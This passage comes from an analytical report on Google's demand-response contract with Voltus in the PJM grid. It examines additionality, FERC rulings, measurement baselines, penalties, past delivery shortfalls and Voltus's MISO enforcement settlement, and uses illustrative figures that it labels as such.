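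There are good reasons to think much of the capacity will be new. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy said the latest auction showed that the current system does not "stimulate demand response" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Contracts through 2040 may bring in customers who couldn't justify buying a battery for PJM's one-year commitments. Google's requirement that the capacity be carbon-free also keeps Voltus from moving over existing customers who rely on diesel generators.

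The strongest proof that the Google capacity is additional would be site-by-site records of which participants had sold demand response in PJM during the previous three years, through any aggregator, and when each battery was installed. Voltus could show these to an auditor, who could publish the totals without naming anyone. PJM's overall figures offer a weaker check. If the capacity is additional, total demand response across all aggregators and private contracts should be about 1,070 MW higher than it would otherwise have been.

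Nobody can observe how many customers would have signed up without the deal, and high prices alone could attract more. A contract could avoid this problem by counting only sites with new equipment or no recent history in the market. Google and Voltus haven't said whether theirs does.

### PJM's own-capacity plan and the federal ruling

PJM had tried to write a version of this bargain into its rules. Under its plan, a new data center that didn't bring its own new capacity could still connect, but it had to accept that PJM would cut its power first when supplies ran short. A large enough contract for new capacity would have protected a data center from those cuts, so every developer would have had a strong reason to sign deals like Google's.

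FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, 2026, less than two weeks before Google and Voltus announced their expansion. According to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026), the commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) adds that FERC kept two small pieces of it.

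Under US law, FERC oversees wholesale electricity markets and transmission between states, while each state oversees the retail service that utilities give their customers. The objection about state authority is that PJM wanted to decide which retail customers would lose power first, and on what terms. The concern about discrimination is that two data centers might draw the same power at the same moment, but only the newer one would risk being cut off.

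An older data center contributes just as much to peak demand as a newer one. A defender of the plan could reply that the newer one causes the grid's capacity shortage, but the same is true of a new factory or housing development. PJM would have needed a better reason to distinguish between older and newer data centers than the order in which customers arrived.

In March, FERC denied the market monitor's request to establish that PJM could refuse large customers it can't serve reliably, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

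In November, PJM filed a different set of reforms, proposing to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could make it easier to see whether supply will keep up with demand, but studying the requests together would not by itself require data centers to pay for new power plants.

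### What obliges Google to match its demand

PJM's rules don't currently require Google to bring new capacity for each new data center. Google will pay through its rates for the capacity that its load-serving entity secures, but that entity can buy existing capacity. If there isn't enough capacity, the whole region shares the shortage.

Google's contract with Voltus is a private agreement, so Voltus could presumably sue if Google stopped paying, but an Ohio household whose rates had gone up could not. Neither company has announced a commitment to delay a data center until the virtual power plant is ready.

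States could impose such a commitment. The October ruling left the issue largely to them, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state could require its utilities to charge large new customers for the capacity bought on their behalf, or to connect them only once they have secured capacity. PJM has said that its backstop purchase also depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland. But PJM covers 13 states and Washington, DC, which share one capacity price. A strict rule in Maryland would do little for customers there if data centers in Ohio were built without securing capacity.

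The market monitor has proposed a stronger requirement across the region. New data centers would have to secure new generation through 15-year contracts, and suppliers whose data center customers have no such contract would have to buy capacity in a separate auction. The American Public Power Association reported that, in an earlier analysis, the monitor said requiring data centers to bring their own generation would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, though the effect of existing data centers would remain.

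A VPP would apparently not satisfy that proposal, because it generates no electricity. The requirement seems too strict for covering a few hours of shortage a year, when an additional cut in demand helps as much as added generation. It makes more sense as data centers multiply, because they also need energy during the rest of the year.

Other customers' bills depend on what all data center developers do, and Google may not be typical of them. It is rich, has a reputation to protect, and is so far the only developer that Voltus has publicly signed up for this product. Supporters of voluntary deals can still point to Google's record. Gayed (2026) argues in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, that Google's nuclear agreement with Constellation, which came three days before FERC's ruling, added supply without a mandate.

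### The Brattle Group's $100 billion

In announcing the expansion, Google and Voltus cited a recent report from the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy. Brattle predicts that US consumers could save more than $100 billion over the next decade if the country made better use of its grid, according to Stan. Consultancies like Brattle often do such studies for clients with a stake in the result. Stan doesn't report who paid for this one or what it assumes, and the figure deserves little weight without that information.

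The $100 billion over ten years is also a national figure for using the grid better in general, not an estimate for this deal. PJM serves about a fifth of the US population, and a fifth of that figure is $2 billion a year, less than a third of what the monitor says data centers added to the cost of the latest auction alone.

The reasoning behind the figure holds when a data center adds demand without requiring new power lines and pays the same rate as everyone else. Suppose a utility's lines cost $100 million a year and carry 1,000 GWh, so the utility has to recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center uses another 100 GWh on those lines, the cost falls to about 9.1 cents. A VPP can help avoid new lines by reducing demand in the few hours when the existing ones would otherwise be too small.

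Even if the deal consists entirely of additional capacity, other customers could pay more for energy. Extra demand tends to raise the energy price for everyone because PJM has to run more expensive plants. A data center adds demand all year, while a VPP reduces it only during events. If 1,070 MW of cuts lowers the price by $20 per MWh during 24 hours of events, when PJM's load is 150,000 MW, buyers save $72 million. If 1,070 MW of constant new demand raises the average price over the year by just 10 cents per MWh, buyers pay about $86 million more. These price changes are invented, but they show that a small year-round increase can outweigh a much larger reduction during events.

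### Participants and everyone else

The benefits to participants are easier to establish. If Google paid the latest auction price and Voltus kept 30%, homes and businesses would receive about $89 million a year. That is equal to 1.4% of the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers.

A participating household still pays for capacity like its neighbors. If it draws 3 kW at the peak, its supplier pays about $356 a year for capacity at the latest auction price, and 38% of that is about $135. The table compares this with what different households might receive, assuming the supplier buys all its capacity in the auction and passes on the full cost.

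| Household | Capacity cost due to data centers | Payment for taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | $135 | $0 | $135 worse off |
| Thermostat, at Connected Savings' yearly rate for ComEd customers | $135 | $10 | $125 worse off |
| Thermostat, at 70% of its auction value | $135 | $76 | $59 worse off |
| Battery supplying 3 kW, at 70% of its auction value | $135 | $227 | $92 better off |

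The $135 comes from all the data centers in PJM's forecast, not from the Google deal. A household that enrolls is better off with the program as long as the payment makes up for any discomfort. Google funds the payments, so they aren't added to the neighbors' bills, whereas a utility running a similar program can recover the cost from all its customers.

Guernsey's "direct economic benefits" are real in that sense, but only for the businesses and homes that sign up. For households outside the program, the most the deal can do in the next few years is keep Google's new demand from worsening the shortage. Their bills would fall only if the deal supplied more capacity than Google's data centers need and the price were free to fall.

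Access to the larger payments is also uneven. Tenants usually can't install a battery, and the households in the last row of the table must have bought one or found someone else to pay for it. If Google's payments put batteries in the homes of many households that could not have afforded them, the program will spread its gains more widely, and the batteries' capacity will be easier to count as additional.

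## Whether promised cuts arrive when they are called

Google's new capacity will help the grid only if homes and businesses use less power when PJM calls on them. PJM has made enough of these calls since June 2025 to judge how reliable such promises are. In summer 2025, customers delivered about two thirds of the cuts they had been paid to have ready.

### Summer 2025

PJM called on demand response six times that summer, in June, July and August. The table uses figures from Langbein's *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (2025) and covers only the customers PJM called each day. Dominion's area is mostly in Virginia.

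| Date | Area | Average hours | MW committed | MW delivered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Mid-Atlantic, Dominion | 7 | 1,387 | 876 | 63% |
| June 24 | All of PJM | 7 | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% |
| June 25 | Mid-Atlantic, Dominion, Allegheny Power | 4 | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% |
| July 28 | Baltimore, Washington, Dominion | 5 | 571 | 386 | 68% |
| July 29 | All of PJM | 6 | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% |
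| August 11 | Baltimore | 10 | 226 | 120 | 53% |
| All six | | | 11,962 | 7,966 | 67% |

Customers in the Baltimore area faced all six events, totaling 36 to 39 hours, while those around Chicago faced two, totaling about ten hours.

In PJM's review, aggregators delivered 61% of their commitments and utilities delivered 112%. Utilities often run household air-conditioning programs, but the review doesn't separate homes from businesses or show whether those programs explain the gap. Voltus is an aggregator, so 61% is the closer comparison, although its own customers may have done better or worse.

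The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reached a similar result by a different method. Its *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025) finds that customers delivered 70% of the expected cuts during the June and July events, or 40,790 of 58,300 MWh.

S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025) reports that Pete Langbein, who manages PJM's demand response operations, called the 67% figure well below anything PJM had seen before, and that the reason was unclear. But PJM had little history to compare it with. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (Langbein, 2025) gives event results for only four of the previous 13 delivery years: 104%, 94%, 78% and 125%. Many customers may have signed up expecting to be paid while almost never being called on to cut their power use.

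### How PJM rates a promised cut

PJM calculates a customer's pledge by subtracting its "firm service level" from its "peak load contribution." The firm service level is a ceiling the customer agrees to stay under during an event, and the peak load contribution is typically its use during five of the grid's highest-demand hours. A factory with a contribution of 4,000 kW and a ceiling of 3,000 kW has pledged 1,000 kW. PJM then multiplies the pledge by its rating for demand response, so at 91% the factory has 910 kW of accredited capacity.

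The rating for 2025/26 was only 77%, so PJM had already discounted the pledges that fell short that summer. Performance was 83% of accredited capacity, according to PJM figures that FERC (2026) cites in an order on penalties.

The rating has since risen to 91%, probably in large part because customers will have to be available for more hours. Through 2026/27, PJM can require cuts between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. in the warmer months and between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. from November through April. From 2027/28, it can require them at any hour of the year. The extra hours make a pledge more valuable if customers keep it, but crediting them with 91% of what they pledge looks generous when they recently delivered 67%.

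### January 2026 and a cut on paper

On January 25, 2026, PJM called for cuts in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas from 2:30 to 7 p.m. PJM scored the response at about 100%, but its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, scored it at 58% in its *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026).

The monitor and PJM disagree about the baseline. The monitor compares a customer's use with an estimate of what it would otherwise have used that day. PJM compares it with the customer's past peak, which can be far higher. The monitor gives the example of a store that closes on Sundays. PJM's method would count the store's low use on a Sunday, such as January 25, as a cut.

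Suppose two stores each have a past peak of 500 kW and an agreed ceiling of 300 kW. When PJM calls, one is closed, and the other is open but ignores the call.

| | Closed store | Open store | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past peak | 500 kW | 500 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Pledged cut | 200 kW | 200 kW | 400 kW |
| Expected use that day without an event | 100 kW | 500 kW | 600 kW |
| Use during the event | 100 kW | 500 kW | 600 kW |
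| Cut from past peak | 400 kW | 0 kW | 400 kW |
| Real cut | 0 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |

PJM's method credits the two stores with all 400 kW they pledged, although neither did anything to reduce its use. The closed store's inflated baseline gives it enough credit to make up for the other store's failure to cut back.

PJM also counts a customer whose use rises above its past peak as having cut nothing, even though the increase makes the shortage worse. In the monitor's example, two customers each pledge 15 MW. One ends up 5 MW below its peak and the other 10 MW above. PJM's method counts only the 5 MW cut out of the 30 MW pledged, for a combined score of 17%. The monitor's method also subtracts the 10 MW increase, which gives minus 17%.

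PJM's approach has some logic. If PJM has bought enough capacity for the closed store to use 500 kW, and the store uses only 100 kW, the grid does have 400 kW to spare. But PJM's operators already knew that many businesses close on Sundays, and when they call for cuts, they need use to fall below what they expected.

The same problem casts doubt on the 125% score for 2022/23, the year of Winter Storm Elliott. The monitor found that customers' use was already low when PJM called on them during the storm, so they had to cut very little more. But for summer 2025 the two methods give nearly the same result, so that shortfall holds whichever is right.

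The monitor asked aggregators why customers had fallen short in January. Some had chosen not to comply, and many appeared to be "fundamentally unable to comply with dispatch instructions in extreme cold weather."

### The July 2026 heat wave

PJM called on demand response across its whole territory on July 2 and 3, 2026. On July 2, most customers had to cut power use from 1:30 until 9:30 p.m., according to Baker. At 5:36 p.m., PJM ordered every enrolled customer around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area to cut immediately. PJM (2026) reported four "pre-emergency" actions and two "emergency" ones that month. The emergency category covers customers whose permits let them run their own generators only when the grid is very short of power.

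The best-known figures for the cuts are 6,113 MW on July 2 and 5,037 MW on July 3. S&P Global reported them as PJM's preliminary estimates of performance, but Baker's presentation identifies them as the reductions that aggregators expected to make. The meter data PJM uses to judge compliance wasn't due until September 14. Aggregators' expectations were too high in 2025. If customers delivered 70% of the expected cut on July 2, the actual cut was about 4,300 MW.

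PJM estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 MW of demand response had allowed it to meet the record peak, according to the industry association Advanced Energy United. Power plants failed too, and about 10% of PJM's generation was out of service that afternoon. The events show that demand response can help in a crisis, but they don't yet show that PJM got all the cuts it paid for.

### Tests, penalties and payments

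Customers do much better in tests than in real events. They scored 103% in tests in 2024/25, but 67% in real events the following summer. A test lasts two hours, and aggregators learn of it by 10 a.m. the day before, which is enough notice for a factory to plan a short pause. Aggregators can also retest customers after a poor result. In the June 2025 events, most customers had one or two hours' notice of a cut that could last until 10 p.m.

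Customers had little to lose by missing a call in the real events of summer 2025, because PJM fines them only during its most severe emergencies and none of those events qualified. PJM had narrowed its definition of such emergencies from 2024/25. Its *Load Management and PRD Event Performance* (2025) concedes that the incentives may be too weak and says PJM expects to call on customers more often as reserves shrink.

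In 2025, the same year that customers failed to deliver a third of their promised cuts, demand response earnings in PJM rose 240%, from about $154 million in 2024 to $523.6 million, by Howland's figures. Emergency demand response made up 88% of the 2025 total. Much of the increase came from the capacity price, which customers receive for being available and which rose ninefold in June 2025.

PJM also pays for the energy customers save during an event. For the five June and July events, it paid $58.3 million for 52,759 MWh, or about $1,100 per MWh. At that rate, a home that cuts 1 kW for 30 hours would earn about $33 before Voltus takes its share. This would be in addition to the roughly $108 its capacity is worth.

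From 2028/29, customers will also pay for missing less severe events, at half the rate for the worst emergencies. Langbein put the full rate for 2027/28 at about $2,300 per MWh, so half would be $1,150. Suppose that a factory pledges 1 MW, earns $108,000 for the year and ignores every call, for a total of 30 hours:

$108,000 − (30 × $1,150) = $73,500

The factory would need to miss about 94 hours of events before the penalties used up its capacity payment. This supports the monitor's complaint that a customer could ignore every call, pay the penalties and still make a profit. The monitor would instead withhold capacity payments in proportion to the shortfall until the customer shows it can make the promised cuts. It also objects that PJM will use the same flawed measurement to set the penalties, and will pay some of the penalty money as bonuses to customers who appear to have exceeded their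 pledges.

FERC approved the new penalties in June 2026 as a real incentive that isn't "overly punitive." It accepted PJM's argument that the rate should be halved because these events may be twice as common and put less stress on the grid. A coalition of PJM's industrial customers supported the change, saying it would encourage participation and better performance. The coalition has a point about participation, because harsh penalties could drive away factories that can usually cut power but occasionally can't stop a production run. But a factory that loses $5,000 for each megawatt-hour it cuts will still do better by ignoring the call and paying the penalty.

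PJM has also tried to stop aggregators with poor records from promising cuts they can't deliver. For the 2027/28 auction, it told those that had delivered less than 85% of their promised cuts to reduce the capacity they claimed from existing customers. Aggregators could avoid the reduction by showing that they had changed their contracts or equipment, or by providing assurances from customers that they would do better.

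### Counting cuts in homes

Aggregators say PJM's measurement rules are too strict for households. Where a home has a smart meter, PJM requires the aggregator to submit its hourly readings, but several utilities make these hard to get. Voltus signed up nearly 20,000 households around Chicago, then found that it couldn't match the readings from the utility, ComEd, to individual customers. AEP Ohio charges $50 for each data request, which can be more than a household earns in a year from cutting its power use.

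Voltus and Mission:data asked FERC to let aggregators measure a sample of homes when they can't reasonably get data for every home. CPower and Leapfrog, two other aggregators, supported the request. The market monitor opposed it, arguing that customers' performance had varied widely during Winter Storm Elliott and that a sample would hide individual failures.

FERC largely sided with the aggregators in its *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026) but left the exact replacement rule for later. Under the method PJM already uses for homes without smart meters, the sample must include at least 75 customers and be large enough to give 90% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true cut. If a sample indicated that a group of homes had cut 50 MW, the error would usually be no more than about 5 MW.

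That is accurate enough to pay a large group if the sample is representative. If the total is right, it matters less that one household did nothing. Voltus also argued that the meters of 100 homes, taken together, are more accurate than the meter at a large power plant. But as with baselines, grouping homes cancels only random errors.

### The MISO settlement

Voltus has previously sold cuts that it had no right to promise. On January 6, 2025, FERC approved a settlement over the company's conduct between October 2016 and June 2020 in MISO, the neighboring grid. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) sets out facts that Voltus and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, accepted as true, though they neither admitted nor denied the violations that FERC's enforcement staff alleged.

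Voltus registered businesses as demand response without their knowledge or consent. It also registered some real customers for larger cuts than they had agreed to. One company that had been registered for 5 MW told Voltus that its facilities could not reduce power at all, but Voltus registered it again the following year. Another company's plant had closed permanently months before Voltus registered it for 2020/21.

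To find businesses, Voltus wrote a program that submitted tens of millions of possible account numbers to the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility, and collected data on the real ones. Of the capacity Voltus sold in MISO for 2017/18, 96% had no matching customer agreement. The share was 49% for 2018/19, 45% for 2019/20 and 29% for 2020/21.

Voltus said it had intended to replace these registrations with real customers before each delivery year began, and that companies in the industry commonly sell before they recruit customers. It did replace some. A MISO employee had also told the company that it didn't need to submit proof of its contracts. But these points don't excuse registering businesses that had refused to take part.

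Voltus agreed to give up $7,080,543 in revenue and pay a civil penalty of $10,919,457, for a total of $18 million. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million, leave the board and never work for the company again. Voltus must report on its compliance each year for two years, or up to four if FERC's staff require it. Since 2021, MISO has required aggregators to submit the signature pages of their customer contracts.

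The settlement isn't evidence that Voltus has done anything similar in PJM. Voltus said it had stopped the practice before the investigation began, and FERC noted that the company cooperated fully. Still, Google is relying on a company that once sold large amounts of capacity without customers to supply it, so independent checks on the new program are especially important.

### What the record means for Google's gigawatt

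PJM's customers delivered 67% of what they had pledged in summer 2025. If Voltus's customers did the same with the roughly 1,176 MW they would have to pledge, the grid would get 788 MW. At the 61% aggregators achieved, it would get 717 MW, about a third less than Google had bought. Better equipment and stronger contracts could raise these figures, and batteries don't depend on people's willingness to stop work or put up with the heat.

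Long events reduce how much power batteries can offer, though. The household battery in the earlier example could supply 3 kW for four hours. Over the eight hours of July 2, it could sustain only 1.5 kW, which would halve its capacity value to about $162 a year. Similarly, if each home in a thermostat program takes part for only three hours, a seven-hour event needs more than twice as many homes as a three-hour event to maintain the same cut.

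Cutting demand in winter requires different equipment than in summer. PJM's record winter peak, about 143,858 MW, came between 8 and 9 a.m. on January 22, 2025, according to PJM. Demand during the next winter's long cold spell peaked at 8:05 a.m. on January 29 (PJM, 2026). Air conditioners can't help then, and turning down electric heat in dangerous cold is a lot to ask of a household. A battery charged overnight is better suited to a short morning peak, but PJM has warned that it may call for cuts twice in one winter day. Without time to recharge, the battery would have to divide its energy between the morning and the evening.

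Repeated calls don't seem to have worn customers out in June 2025. By the monitor's measure, they delivered 69%, 71% and 69% of their promised cuts on three consecutive days. Customers could still tire of the calls over several years. A factory that earns $108,000 a year for 30 hours of cuts receives $3,600 an hour. If PJM's calls rise to 100 hours a year and the payment stays the same, the factory receives $1,080 an hour and may decide to leave the program.

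After MISO's 2017/18 auction produced a lower price than Voltus had expected, customers representing 96% of the capacity it had sold no longer wanted to take part. Steady payments from Google through 2040 should keep customers from leaving if prices fall again, but they could still leave if they are called more often. If Voltus has also sold the capacity in PJM's auction, it must replace the customers who leave or pay a penalty of at least 120% of the capacity price. At a capacity price of $325 per MW-day, a shortfall of 100 MW would cost about $14 million a year. The penalty gives Voltus a strong reason to keep enough customers enrolled, but it doesn't depend on whether they respond when PJM calls.

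Guernsey told Heatmap that the first phase is oversubscribed, which is encouraging about recruitment and could provide a useful margin. If the first phase is the 100 MW from June, Voltus would need pledges of about 164 MW to deliver that much at the aggregators' 61% rate. Guernsey didn't say how large the surplus is. Voltus could give a better indication of whether pledged cuts will arrive by publishing how much its existing PJM customers cut on July 2 and 3, compared with what they would otherwise have used.
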